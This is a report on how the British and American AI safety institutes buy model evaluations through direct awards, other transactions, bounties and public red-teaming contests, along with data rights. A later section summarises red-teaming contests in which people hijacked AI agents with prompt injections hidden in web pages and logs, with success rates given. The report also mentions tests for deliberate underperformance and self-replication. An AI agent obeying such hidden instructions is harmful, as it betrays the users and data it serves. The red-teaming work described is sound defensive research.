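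Smaller purchases are easier to make without competition. Since October 2025, a US federal agency can generally spend up to $15,000 without asking for rival quotes, as long as the price is reasonable. For purchases up to $350,000, it can approach one supplier if it decides that only one is reasonably available, with much less paperwork than for a larger purchase. UK AISI's £235,084 contract with FutureHouse was worth about $300,000, so a US agency could now use these rules for a contract of that size.

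NIST doesn't appear to have published any sole-source award for CAISI's evaluations. It received two bids for the Analygence cyber order and signed chemistry and biology agreements with five organisations. SecureBio's order under one of those agreements is the closest candidate, because NIST hasn't disclosed whether anyone else competed for it. The order was worth about $332,000 and took effect 16 days after the limit rose to $350,000. The timing may be a coincidence, and SecureBio had already got its agreement by answering a public request.

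### UK AISI's direct awards

DSIT's direct awards began before UK AISI existed, with contracts for the government taskforce that preceded it.

| Supplier | Date | Value | Work | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty | 5 September 2023 | £487,325 | AI safety research services | Unclear |
| Trail of Bits | 18 September 2023 | £406,100 | Evaluations of cyber capabilities | Evaluations |
| Pattern Labs | 15 January 2024 | £293,151, raised from £195,434 | Cyber evaluations, analysis of safeguards, advice | Mostly evaluations |
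| FutureHouse | 18 January 2024 | £235,084 | Biology evaluations of models with tools | Evaluations |
| Turing Innovations | 12 March 2024 | £160,750 | Red-teaming with human experts | Evaluations |
| Mila | 2 June 2025 at the earliest | £720,000 | Staff for the International AI Safety Report | Support |
| SaferAI | 2 October 2025 | £63,543 | Review of UK AISI's risk assessment methods | Support |
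| Avella Security | 6 July 2026 at the latest | Unknown | Security and programme support | Support |

The government made all the evaluation awards within about six months, while it was still building its testing team, and the later ones were for support. By the summer of 2024, UK AISI was holding competitions for evaluation work, so it seems to have used direct awards mainly to get started.

Pattern Labs, a security company that tests AI models, began work on 1 February 2024. In April DSIT (2024) changed the contract's end date to 25 April and raised its value by £97,717. The increase is exactly 50%, the most that the 2015 regulations allowed for a single addition of services from the same contractor. DSIT didn't give the legal basis for the change, but the match suggests that it added as much as it could without a new procurement.

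The date of this contract is uncertain. DSIT's record on Contracts Finder gives an award date of 15 January, but DSIT's *Cyber, Safeguarding and Advisory Work* (2024) gives a contract date of 9 February, after work had started. DSIT also published the notice on 9 February, so an official may have entered that day's date. The same may have happened with FutureHouse, because DSIT (2024) published that notice on 18 January, the supposed day of signature. If so, FutureHouse signed earlier.

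The Turing Innovations contract was at first too small for a notice on Find a Tender. A later change took it over the threshold, and DSIT then published a notice, *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts* (2024), for transparency. A direct award can therefore grow past the threshold before a notice appears on Find a Tender.

DSIT justified the first five awards in the table in nearly the same way, saying that only the named company could supply the services "owing to technical reasons". DSIT's *AI Safety Research Services* (2023) refers to a "unique capability" of Faculty's but doesn't describe it, so an outsider can't check the claim.

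DSIT explained its choice much better when it hired Mila, a research institute in Montreal. UK AISI runs the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI risks, and needed an organisation to recruit and pay the report's writers, designers and editors. Ministers had already appointed Yoshua Bengio, Mila's director, as the report's chair. In its transparency notice, *International Resource* (2025), DSIT argued that the writers had to be accountable to Bengio and that no other employer could provide that accountability. The argument is reasonable, though the government had limited its own options by choosing the chair first.

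The Mila award also took longer than planned. DSIT published the transparency notice on 23 April 2025 and hoped to sign as early as 1 May. It didn't publish the award notice until 19 May, and the standstill pushed the earliest signing date to 2 June, 40 days after the first notice. DSIT has been quicker with some competitions, such as the RAND Europe order, which it awarded 14 days after bids closed.

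DSIT awarded Avella's contract faster. DSIT (2026) published the transparency notice on 16 June, the award notice on 22 June and the contract details on 6 July, so it signed within 20 days of the first notice. It described the contract as short-term and said UK AISI needed "immediate continuity of delivery".

SaferAI's contract is the smallest, and perhaps the most unusual because UK AISI paid the company to examine the institute's own methods. DSIT's *Justification* (2025) again cites technical reasons for awarding the contract without competition. The work was below the Act's original threshold, so DSIT probably didn't need a special ground to do this.

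### Is the market really thin?

Direct awards are easiest to justify if very few organisations can test frontier models. No government appears to publish a count of qualified evaluators, so the best available evidence is the number of bids. UK AISI's competitions have each drawn between 2 and 18 bids.

The record in cyber is hard to reconcile with there being only one capable supplier. In September 2023, DSIT concluded that only Trail of Bits could develop a set of cyber evaluations. DSIT's *Impact Assessment of Global Proliferation of AI Cyber Capabilities on National Security* (2023) also says the company had a "unique capability". In January 2024, DSIT concluded that only Pattern Labs could supply cyber evaluations and advice on safeguards. The two jobs may have been quite different, but when DSIT held a competition for cyber and autonomy research in 2025, it received 18 bids. Even if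 only a third of those bidders were good enough, DSIT had six to choose from.

The 2025 bids make it harder to justify a direct award for similar work now, but they don't prove that DSIT was wrong in 2023, when the field was smaller.

Biology has fewer suppliers, but more than one. DSIT chose FutureHouse without competition in January 2024, and by July the department had received four bids for an order of chemistry and biology benchmarks. FutureHouse may still have been the only candidate for its job, because a test in which the model uses scientific tools is harder to produce than a fixed set of questions. The later open tender, for a wider range of work, drew three bids.

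Some organisations also appear on more than one government's list. Deloitte firms have agreements with both DSIT and NIST, and SecureBio is on the American and EU lists. The three British bids and five American agreements therefore represent fewer than eight independent groups of experts. The shortage is probably worst for studies that need a laboratory, knowledge of weapons and a security clearance, since each requirement rules out some of the people who meet the others.

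An order can attract few bids for reasons other than a lack of expertise. Only two companies bid for the order that Prolific won, but few companies can recruit up to 25,000 people for one study. DSIT hasn't published how many bids Faculty's competed order for safeguards testing attracted, so it is hard to tell how many companies could do that work.

Developers may soon compete for the same evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and Anthropic committed to this on its own. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

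These promises will probably reduce the supply of testers at first. Institutes want the people who can judge a frontier developer's work from the inside for their own hardest tests, and losing five of them would noticeably reduce the capacity of a nonprofit with 30 staff. Conflicts of interest could rule out more. UK AISI might not want someone embedded at OpenAI to evaluate OpenAI's next model, and a rival developer might not want that person to see its own. Question writers and participant recruiters should be less affected, because they don't need to work inside a developer's offices.

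Over several years, the effect could reverse, though too late to help an institute that needs a virologist next month. Steady work from developers would let testing organisations train more people, some of whom would later work for governments. This depends on how many evaluators developers hire and whether those people come from existing testers.

### Price, dependence and closed markets

A buyer with only one offer can't tell whether another company would have charged less. DSIT listed price as the criterion for several of these awards, although it received only one tender for each. Pattern Labs, which got the 50% increase, hadn't faced a rival for its original contract either.

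But competition didn't clearly lower the price of Deloitte's open tender either. The four contracts that clearly bought evaluations were also modest, totalling about £1.1 million, less than a quarter of the maximum value of the cyber and autonomy order. Overpaying by 20% on all four would have cost about £180,000, which might be acceptable if the institute got its first tests months earlier.

Dependence is a more serious worry. The first contract gives a supplier knowledge that others lack, which the buyer can then cite as a reason for the next direct award. Avella seems to be an example. On 30 October 2025, DSIT gave the company a three-month contract worth £98,736 to pass on cybersecurity expertise to a permanent member of staff (Contracts Finder, 2025). The record doesn't mention UK AISI. Stotles' contract-tracking page, *Service of a cyber security expert*, lists a later value of £164,560,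 equal to five months at the original rate. In June 2026, UK AISI still needed Avella for continuity.

For the October contract, DSIT cited the rule about incompatible services and disproportionate technical difficulties. It is hard to see why another company's cybersecurity training would have been incompatible with Avella's. DSIT also published that justification only after the award, blaming an "administrative oversight", so rivals didn't get the advance warning the Act is supposed to give them.

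It would be wasteful to replace a supplier halfway through a security project just to show that others could do the work. The buyer can limit its dependence on the supplier by making the first contract short and requiring the supplier to hand over its code and documentation.

Direct awards can also keep newcomers out of the market. In 2023, DSIT published the Faculty and Trail of Bits awards 29 and 18 days after signing them, so a competitor would have learned that the government was buying AI evaluations only after the work was under way. Faculty later won the safeguards order in a competition, when it probably had more experience of government AI work than most of its rivals.

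Direct awards do the least harm when the buyer uses them for a small first job and opens the next one to everyone. Trail of Bits and Pattern Labs had received the earlier direct awards, but Rethink Priorities won UK AISI's cyber and autonomy order. In biology, DSIT moved from the FutureHouse contract to a competed order in less than six months.

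## Do other transactions and commercial solutions openings give civilian agencies a faster route?

An other transaction would let CAISI pay an outside tester without following most federal procurement rules. NIST has had the power to sign such agreements for AI work since January 2021, before CAISI existed. CAISI is not known to have used one for an evaluation, and there is little evidence that doing so would have gotten it test results much sooner.

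An other transaction isn't a contract, a grant or a cooperative agreement. Neither statute nor regulation defined the term when Halchin (2011) explained it to members of Congress in *Other Transaction (OT) Authority*.

### What it leaves out

Most of the legal requirements for contracts and financial assistance don't apply to other transactions, according to the Department of Energy's *Guide to Other Transactions* (2023). The agency doesn't have to run a competition under the Federal Acquisition Regulation or include the regulation's standard clauses. The agency and its partner can negotiate the payment schedule, accounting and data rights. Unlike a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), the agreement can also give the partner government money.

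This freedom is meant to attract companies that avoid government work. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) lists their usual worries as intellectual property, slow awards and the need for a special accounting system. The accounting requirement matters less for AI testing, because small businesses are already exempt from the federal cost accounting standards.

The agency still needs money from Congress and a purpose that its authorising statute covers, and its officials are still subject to conflict-of-interest law. The agency can also add its own conditions. In a research call for its semiconductor programme, NIST requires recipients to list the individuals involved and approves all of them before research starts. To add someone later, the recipient has to submit a form and wait for NIST to approve the new list. If CAISI copied that condition, a tester couldn't bring in an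 extra virologist at short notice, even if the rest of the agreement was flexible.

### Defence and civilian powers

Under its two main powers, the Defense Department can fund basic, applied and advanced research (10 U.S.C. 4021) and prototypes that would make its forces more effective (10 U.S.C. 4022). A prototype agreement normally requires either a significant role for a company new to defence work or at least a third of the funding from outside the government.

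The prototype power also speeds up the next purchase. The department can give its partner a follow-on production agreement without another competition if it chose that partner competitively and the prototype succeeded.

Civilian agencies differ in their authority to use other transactions. MITRE's *Agencies Authorized to Use OT's* shows that the Department of Homeland Security can fund prototypes on the defence model, while the National Science Foundation can use other transactions for its technology directorate. MITRE lists no restrictions for NASA, but the agency seems to lack the defence authority for follow-on work. A legislative proposal from the General Services Administration (GSA) would give NASA that authority.

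MITRE's entry for the Commerce Department is misleading. MITRE cites only 15 U.S.C. 4659 and says there are no restrictions, but the statute covers only the department's responsibilities "under this chapter", which concerns semiconductors. The entry also omits two powers that belong to NIST itself.

NIST's broader power is in the U.S. Code's *Establishment, functions, and activities* (2024). Since August 2022, NIST has been able to enter into other transactions "as may be necessary in the conduct of its work", on terms it considers appropriate. The second power, in a separate section on AI standards, dates from January 2021. That section allows NIST to support research on AI security, resistance to attacks, and safety benchmarks. A 2022 amendment added testbeds, including ones for finding the conditions in which AI systems fail.

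| Statute | What it covers | Could it pay for AI evaluation? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. 4021 | Defence research | Yes, for defence research on testing methods |
| 10 U.S.C. 4022 | Defence prototypes and follow-on production | Yes, for a new testing tool that defence agencies need |
| 15 U.S.C. 272(b)(4) | NIST's work in general | Probably, including work for CAISI |
| 15 U.S.C. 278h-1(b)(5) | NIST's work on AI standards | Probably; benchmarks are among the listed topics |
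| 15 U.S.C. 4659(a)(1) | Commerce's semiconductor programmes | Only if the work serves those programmes |

It is less certain that NIST could use these powers just to buy test results. The Federal Grant and Cooperative Agreement Act requires a procurement contract when an agency mainly wants a service for itself, and neither NIST statute contains an explicit exception. A losing company could argue that private tests of one unreleased model are such a service.

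NIST could reply that Congress deliberately listed other transactions next to contracts and let NIST set the terms. That is reasonable, but NIST would be safer using an other transaction to develop a new testing method with a partner, and a contract to buy routine tests.

### Has CAISI used one?

CAISI's known paid evaluation work has come through basic ordering agreements and an order under an existing contract, but NIST uses other transactions elsewhere. Its *Broad Agency Announcement* (2025) for semiconductors offers only other transactions, for projects of up to five years. NIST also planned to use one for its manufacturing institute and may have used one for MITRE's two AI centres.

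Congress should have more complete information, because the Commerce secretary must report every year to four congressional committees on when NIST used its general power, for what purpose and why it needed to. The law doesn't require the department to publish these reports.

CAISI may have avoided other transactions because of the legal doubt, or because its purchases were too small to justify negotiating special terms. It may also lack staff who know how to write such agreements.

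### How a commercial solutions opening works

An other transaction is a type of agreement, and a commercial solutions opening is a way to choose the supplier. An agency can use them together if it is authorized to use both.

1. The agency announces the subjects it is interested in. The General Services Administration's *Commercial Solutions Opening (CSO)* (2025), first published on 17 December, listed topics for the 2026 fiscal year but told companies not to send proposals yet.
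2. It then publishes a specific problem and its objectives. CAISI, for example, might ask for a way to detect a model that deliberately does badly on tests. It wouldn't have to specify how many questions to write or what software to use.
3. Companies reply with a short solution brief. GSA asks for only minimal corporate and technical information at this stage.
4. Specialists judge each brief on its merits. This makes it easier to consider a laboratory study alongside a piece of software, which would be hard to compare in an ordinary tender.
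5. The agency usually invites the best candidates to present their ideas or submit a full proposal. A company whose idea doesn't fit has therefore wasted a few pages of work instead of a complete bid.
6. The two sides negotiate the price and the work, then sign.

The civilian version of the commercial solutions opening is a pilot programme for GSA and the Department of Homeland Security. Congress created it in the defence act for 2017 and amended it in the act for 2023. The authority appears to run until 30 September 2027, so an agency that started in October 2026 would have just under a year to use it. GSA's legislative proposals include a similar buying method, listed under standardising defence and civilian powers, which suggests that most civilian agencies still don't have it.

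NIST isn't part of the pilot, but it could ask GSA to buy on its behalf. GSA's notice came from a unit that buys for defence agencies. The notice lists red-teaming as one of several AI techniques to improve decision-making, so GSA may not have been looking for anyone to test frontier models.

NIST could also use its own powers to get much of the same benefit. Its semiconductor call already invites proposals for "research, prototyping, and commercial solutions" and leads to other transactions. A similar call for AI testing could set out several problems and accept proposals throughout the year.

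The defence version goes further. Under the 2026 defence act, a company that wins an openly competed solutions opening can receive a follow-on production contract without further competition, according to Nextgov's *NDAA* (2026). The Department of Defense's *DoD RFO Deviation Part 12* also allows buyers to use the simpler commercial procedures for services chosen through a solutions opening, even when those services don't meet the usual definition of a commercial service.

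### How much time do they save?

Good measurements of speed are scarce. GSA promises "fast track vendor selection timelines" for its pilot but doesn't give a number of days. GAO examined 13 federal AI acquisitions in depth but didn't report an average award time for other transactions, and concluded it was too soon to tell which ways of buying AI work best. Four of the agencies weren't systematically recording lessons from their AI purchases, so better evidence may take a while.

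Senior leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that ordinary contracts can take two years to award, including up to a year for approvals. This is the officials' own account, and it covers only their department. NIST signed its chemistry and biology agreements 134 days after the first notice, so an other transaction could have saved far less time there.

An other transaction might not have saved much of that time either. NIST could have revised its statement of work late under any instrument, and the award might still have needed the cost-efficiency approvals.

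Flexible terms don't guarantee a fast signature. One large award from NIST's semiconductor office took about six months to finalize after the office had chosen the company. xLight (2025), which is developing a laser for chip manufacturing, announced a letter of intent for $150 million on 1 December. NIST had signed the final award by 2 June 2026, 183 days later, when it published *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS Incentives with xLight* (2026). The award may have been an other transaction, since the office's research call offers only those. It was also hundreds of times larger than SecureBio's order for CAISI, so a small testing agreement should be quicker to negotiate.

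CAISI may find it easier to save time by using simplified procedures. Federal agencies can already use these for commercial services worth up to $9 million, as GSA explains in its legislative proposals. They usually involve shorter solicitations, looser competition rules and very little paperwork. SecureBio's order and the Analygence cyber order were both well under the $9 million limit.

The difficulty is that an AI evaluation may not count as a commercial service. Red-teaming probably does, because testing companies also sell it to developers, but it is less clear whether a secret test built only for the government does. However, the Defense Department's rules point to a statute that also lets civilian agencies treat services for defence against cyber, nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attack as commercial. CAISI could argue that its weapons and cyber evaluations serve this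 purpose, though measuring a threat only indirectly helps defend against an attack.

### The Defense Department's 2025 agreements

In July 2025, the Defense Department awarded other transactions to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The four ceilings total $800 million, 80 times CAISI's reported annual allocation, though the department may spend less.

GAO gives the month of these awards but not when the department approached the companies, so supporters who cite them as evidence that the government can contract quickly with frontier developers can't calculate the lead time from GAO's account.

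The agreements are also a poor template for buying evaluations. The department wanted to adopt advanced AI faster, so it bought AI capabilities from the companies that make the models. An independent evaluation has to come from someone other than the model's developer. It also requires new work, such as writing a set of virology questions and having experts check them, rather than access to an existing product.

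Project Linchpin, the Army's programme to build shared AI infrastructure, is a closer defence example. It includes test and evaluation services, and GAO describes that purchase as a contract. So even a department with broad powers to use other transactions doesn't necessarily choose them for testing.

### Can a recurring evaluation be a prototype?

This question matters most to agencies that follow the defence rules. Under defence law, a "prototype" can be a proof of concept, a pilot project or a new process, so the first version of an evaluation could qualify. For example, a company might simulate a power company's network, let several AI agents attack it and show that the scores distinguish stronger hackers from weaker ones.

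Running the finished test on every new model is harder to describe as a prototype, because by then the agency knows the test works and is buying a service. An agency could argue that evaluations never stop being prototypes, since each generation of models needs harder tasks. That argument is convincing if the testers have to invent a new method, such as a way to measure many agents working together, but much weaker if they only replace 50 old questions with 50 new ones.

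A defence agency could solve the problem by funding the prototype first and moving the regular tests to a follow-on agreement, but it has to plan for this from the start. In 2018 GAO upheld Oracle's protest against a large Army cloud-computing agreement, partly because the original prototype agreement hadn't provided for follow-on production.

NIST's statutes don't mention prototypes, so the agency doesn't need to show that an evaluation is one. But they also don't provide for a follow-on award without competition. If NIST developed a test under an other transaction and then wanted a contract to run it every month, it would have to hold a competition or find another exception. It could keep paying for the tests under the original agreement, but the arrangement would look more and more like an ordinary purchase.

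### Competition, secrecy and staff

Critics worry that an agency will use its freedom to favour companies it already knows. Supporters can reply that the law doesn't prevent competition, and that an open call with short briefs may attract more small testers than a conventional tender. Either can happen, depending on how the agency chooses its partner. CAISI could publish every call and accept briefs from anyone, which would address most of this criticism but add a few weeks.

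Losing bidders also have fewer grounds to protest because, as with cooperative agreements, GAO generally considers only a timely claim that the agency should have used a contract. This protects the agency from delay but removes a reason to document its selection carefully.

GAO has found that other transactions risk being less accountable and transparent than ordinary contracts. That would be a loss in AI testing, where much of the public evidence about CAISI's suppliers comes from procurement notices and contract-tracking companies. NIST's annual reports help Congress, but competing laboratories can't use unpublished reports to find out what CAISI is buying. The need to keep test questions secret justifies withholding part of an agreement, but not the supplier, price or date, which CAISI could publish voluntarily.

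Staffing may be the hardest problem. A contracting officer needs separate authority as an agreements officer to sign other transactions, and because these have no standard clauses, the terms depend heavily on the officer's judgement. NIST has at least one agreements officer for its semiconductor call, who could perhaps help CAISI. Agencies also need technical staff to define the work and assess proposals. Officials at all five agencies in GAO's review, including Commerce, reported trouble getting enough of these staff.

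The Defense Department first funded Maven, a programme that uses AI to find possible targets in images, without well-defined requirements because it wanted the technology quickly. Officials then found that they couldn't hold suppliers to weekly deliverables and had to add performance measures to later contracts. An evaluation bought this way might arrive before a model's release but fail to measure what CAISI needs to know.

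Maven's officials also reported a more useful approach, in which they gave several companies relatively small contracts to try out their products before committing to larger purchases. CAISI could give three testers small contracts to work on the same difficult problem, then negotiate a longer agreement only with the team whose test worked. It could reuse the terms for later projects, so the first agreement would take the most effort. That effort could be worthwhile for several years of joint research on new evaluations, but probably not for a single order the size of SecureBio's, which was $332,000.

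## What can prizes, bounties and public red-teaming provide?

A government can also publish a task, let anyone try it, and pay only the people who succeed. Entrants therefore take the risk that a test turns out to be too easy, whereas NIST pays Analygence for its hours either way.

Prizes, bounties and public red-teaming work best when success is easy to check. If the challenge is to make an AI agent send money to the wrong account, the judges only need to look at the account. An answer to a virology question is much harder to judge, and the buyer may have to pay an expert to do it.

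### The American rules

In January 2011, Congress gave federal agencies a general power to run prize competitions. Under *Prize competitions* (15 U.S.C. 3719), a prize must stimulate innovation that could advance the agency's mission. CAISI could offer one for a reliable way to tell whether a test was in a model's training data.

The agency first publishes the subject, the rules, the size of the prize and the basis for choosing a winner. It can't announce the competition until it has the prize money or a written commitment for it. The other main rules cover entrants, judges and intellectual property:

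- A company can win money only if it is incorporated in the United States and has its main place of business there. An individual has to be a citizen or permanent resident. Federal employees can't enter as part of their jobs.
- Judges may come from outside the government, but they can't work for an entrant, have a financial interest in one or be related to one.
- The government gets no rights in an entrant's intellectual property without written consent. It can negotiate a licence.

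The nationality rule is a serious limit for AI testing, because CAISI couldn't use this law to pay a talented red-teamer in London. The rule on judges may also be awkward in such a small field, because if a testing nonprofit entered, none of its staff could be judges.

An agency can hire an outside organisation to run a prize competition. The agency can also accept private money for the prizes as long as it gives the donor no special treatment, so a developer could help fund a contest to break its own model.

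The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Prize Competitions* (2020) found limited information on whether federal prizes spur innovation or save money compared with grants and contracts. CAISI isn't known to have run its own prize for evaluations, though it has helped judge a privately run competition.

### UK AISI's Evaluation Sourcing Fund

In October 2024 DSIT hired a small company, Smarter Society, to administer a fund for buying evaluations from outsiders. According to Contracts Finder (2025), UK AISI wanted to "massively increase" the number of evaluations in its suite. DSIT used a dynamic purchasing system and made the award 12 days after bids closed on 9 October. The £2.3 million contract, which Stotles lists as *AISI Evaluation Sourcing Fund Administration*, ran until 31 March 2025.

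DSIT published the award notice on 9 October 2025, 353 days after making the award and six months after the contract ended. While the fund was open, nobody could have learned from the notice who was handling the money.

Companies House's *Filing history for SMARTER SOCIETY LIMITED (09874339)* shows that the company had filed micro-company accounts for the year to June 2023. DSIT didn't publish a breakdown of the £2.3 million, but a company that small would be unlikely to charge that much for five months of administration, so most of the money was probably meant for the people who built the tests.

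The fund probably paid for UK AISI's public bounty for evaluations. UK AISI launched the bounty on 5 November 2024, 15 days after Smarter Society's contract began, and finished work was due 16 days before the contract ended. The fund and the bounty were also both meant to enlarge UK AISI's suite of tests. But the contract notice doesn't mention the bounty, and the bounty page doesn't mention Smarter Society. The fund may also have covered more than the bounty, which was only for autonomous systems. The notice describes UK AISI's research on harmful requests that models refuse and ways to get around those refusals.

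### The bounty's terms

UK AISI asked for tests of what a model can do on its own, such as copying itself across the internet. It also asked for agent scaffolding, the tools and software that help a model carry out a long task.

Applicants first submitted a design, which a member of UK AISI's technical staff reviewed. Applicants whose evaluation designs passed this review received £2,000 for computing costs, then built the evaluation with feedback along the way. UK AISI expected to pay £100 to £200 per hour of development for a successful task, or £3,000 to £15,000 in total, and more for exceptional work.

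UK AISI's bounty therefore paid for both results and effort. Applicants whose tests failed got only the computing money, while successful applicants were paid partly for the time they spent building the test. METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI systems work on their own, instead offered $300 for each hour a professional would need to complete the task. A ten-hour task could therefore earn its author $3,000 even if it took little time to devise. METR paid out more than $100,000 and stopped taking submissions in November 2024, the same month UK AISI started taking them.

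UK AISI extended the deadline for designs from 30 November to 14 December because interest was higher than expected. It promised feedback by 19 January and hoped to receive most of the finished work by 15 February. The final deadline was 15 March, 130 days after the launch, though UK AISI couldn't make anyone finish. DSIT's open tender took more than 130 days just to produce a signed contract with Deloitte.

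UK AISI doesn't appear to have published how many people applied, how much it paid them or how many tests it accepted. In July 2025 DSIT signed its order with Rethink Priorities for research and evaluations in the same field, so it evidently still needed a regular supplier despite the bounty.

### What does a usable test cost?

Besides paying the author, UK AISI had to check the work and keep it running. *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, by Black, Arbeid and colleagues, required scoring to be fully automatic. The author had to show that a model or a person could complete at least one example, then read the logs of a frontier model's attempt to make sure it hadn't failed because of a software fault. The code had to pass automatic checks before an official reviewed it.

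After approving a test, UK AISI added it to a private collection and took over its maintenance. The standard also recommended tests that models were unlikely to master within 12 to 24 months. A test that models master in three months is not good value, even at £3,000.

UK AISI hasn't published the results, so this example can only illustrate the cost. Suppose that 100 people apply and 30 of them build a test. Staff spend two hours on each application, 20 on each finished test, and another 20 installing and maintaining each test they accept. Staff time costs £75 an hour, and the average bounty is £9,000, the middle of UK AISI's range.

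| Cost | 15 tests accepted | 5 tests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Bounties | £135,000 | £45,000 |
| Computing money for 30 authors | £60,000 | £60,000 |
| Staff time | £82,500 | £67,500 |
| Total | £277,500 | £172,500 |
| Cost per usable test | £18,500 | £34,500 |

On these assumptions, a usable test costs two to four times as much as the bounty, excluding the administrator's fee. The acceptance rate matters most, because UK AISI also spends money and time on submissions that fail. In the first case, staff spend 1,100 hours on the programme, about 30 weeks of one person's time. An institute short of engineers might prefer to pay a contractor to do more of the checking.

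The size of the fund gives another rough estimate of the cost per test. If UK AISI had spent all £2.3 million and received 50 usable tests, each would have cost £46,000 before staff time. It would have needed about 135 usable tests to bring that down to £17,000, the top of the normal range plus the computing money.

### A public contest to break AI agents

Red-teaming suits a crowd better than test-writing does, because a computer can check most of the results. UK AISI sponsored the best-documented example of public red-teaming with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Gray Swan, an AI security company in Pittsburgh, ran it on its Arena platform from 8 March to 6 April 2025.

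The organisers created 44 scenarios in which an AI agent had simulated tools and rules to follow, such as keeping patients' medical records private. Participants tried to make the agents break those rules, without knowing which of the 22 models they were attacking. New scenarios arrived each week. Automated judges gave the first verdict, and government experts could settle appeals. CAISI joined UK AISI as a judge only near the end, as Gray Swan (2025) announced on 2 April.

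*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public red-teaming competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack AI agents and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Every model failed repeatedly. Attacks hidden in material the agent read, such as a web page or a log file, succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. Attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on weaker ones too, and larger or more capable models weren't consistently safer.

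The contest also produced a benchmark. The researchers filtered the successful attacks with a stricter automated judge and kept up to five for each combination of scenario and model. Across 44 scenarios and 22 models, they kept 4,700 out of a possible 4,840, so contestants had supplied enough good attacks for nearly every combination. The researchers then ran the benchmark on 19 models, including two that hadn't been in the contest. Most agents broke the rules in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 attempts.

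The prize pool was $171,800, with rewards for the number of successful attacks, for speed and for being first to break a model. That comes to less than $3 per successful attack, or about $37 for each attack in the benchmark. These figures exclude the cost of building the scenarios, running the models 1.8 million times and judging appeals. UK AISI doesn't appear to have published its share of the total cost.

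These prices depend on people who don't need the money. Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* described a security engineer at a games company who started for fun and had earned $10,000 from more than 1,000 challenges on the platform over almost a year, or less than $10 each. A government can't count on that enthusiasm for duller work, such as checking the answers to 600 chemistry questions.

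### From one contest to a regular service

Gray Swan later ran a contest solely on hidden attacks, which UK AISI and CAISI helped design. Participants had to hijack an agent without the user noticing (Dziemian, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, 2026). *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 people submitted 67,634 attacks against 13 models in the main rounds, and that 8,648 of them, about one in eight, succeeded. Every model was vulnerable to at least some of the attacks.

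The competition now runs regularly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the AI company Reflection, lists rounds in late 2025, early 2026, April, June, July and August. Regular rounds are more useful for testing new models than a single contest, because the next one may be only a month or two away. Judges and organisers can also build on earlier rounds.

However, Gray Swan isn't a neutral host. It sells security services to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and uses attacks from the Arena to train its commercial software. One of its founders is on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Gray Swan (2026) says that it pays for its public evaluations itself and has a published policy on conflicts of interest, but developers helped to sponsor these competitions. Using government judges and keeping the models anonymous reduces the risk that a sponsor gets an easier test.

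Other government programmes have used smaller or more specialised groups. In January 2025 the Defense Department announced the results of a crowdsourced pilot in military medicine, organised with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested three language models on summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice, and reported over 800 possible weaknesses and biases. Members of the public would probably have missed many of these, because it takes medical training to notice when a summary omits an important symptom.

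NIST's ARIA programme combines red-teaming with ordinary model tests and field tests, in which people use an AI application much as they would in daily life. Its pilot included everyday tasks such as planning meals. This design makes ARIA better suited to studying how AI affects its users than to finding out whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

### Which work can't be crowdsourced?

Classified tests are the clearest example of work that doesn't suit a public prize. Participants would need security clearances, and the announcement could reveal what the government was worried about, because US prize law requires the agency to publish the competition's subject and the basis for choosing a winner.

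Public contests are poorly suited to testing whether a model can help someone make biological or chemical weapons, even when the tests aren't classified. If a contest paid people to extract dangerous instructions from a model, the organiser would end up collecting those instructions and would need experts to check whether they worked. Entrants could also get into legal trouble. Under the US statute, running a prize doesn't make the government responsible for entrants' compliance with export-control and nonproliferation law.

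The 2025 contest included several unreleased models, with their names hidden. This shows that a developer can let strangers attack a new model through a website if it is willing to take the risk. But it is unlikely to give thousands of strangers a version with its safeguards removed, which CAISI sometimes gets. Some developers limit who can take part. *FLARE-AI* (2026) notes that Anthropic's safety bounty is open only to invited researchers.

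Keeping test questions secret is also difficult, because every author knows the answers to their own. UK AISI had authors work in a private copy of its code repository and include a unique string of characters, which helps show later whether the test has ended up in a model's training data. METR told its authors to keep their tasks off the public web. But neither organisation can easily find out whether an author has also shown their task to a developer.

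A contest can't replace an uplift study either. Its participants choose to enter and may be unusually skilled or persistent, so a 27% success rate doesn't mean that an ordinary criminal would succeed 27% of the time. UK AISI needs a controlled group to estimate that rate, so it pays Prolific to recruit participants. Concluding that a model is safe because nobody won the prize would be just as risky, since the best attackers may have decided that the prize wasn't worth their time.

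## Who owns the tests that a contractor builds?

A government that pays a company to write a test doesn't automatically own the test, and the company may be free to publish it. Both depend on the contract's data rights terms, which set out how the government and the contractor may use and disclose what the contract produces.

These terms matter more for AI tests than for most software, such as a payroll program, which works just as well after its code becomes public. Published test questions can end up in models' training data, and nobody can reliably remove them from every copy of the web, so a single publication can permanently spoil the test.

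A supplier may also want to sell the same test to developers. A developer that runs a good virology test before release may find a danger early. But it could also train its model to refuse exactly those questions, and the government would then learn little from the test about how the model handles similar ones.

The institute's own rights have to last for years because it may later want to correct a wrong answer, replace questions that have become too easy, or let an allied institute run the test. The Federal Emergency Management Agency has an AI system that assesses disaster damage, but its officials told GAO that they couldn't share the results with other federal and state bodies because they hadn't obtained the necessary rights when they awarded the contract.

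### The American contract clauses

US civilian agencies usually start from a standard clause, *52.227-14 Rights in Data-General* (2014). It gives the government unlimited rights in data "first produced in the performance of this contract". The government can use, change or publish this data for any purpose, and let others do the same. "Data" means any recorded information, so it includes test questions, experts' answers and grading software.

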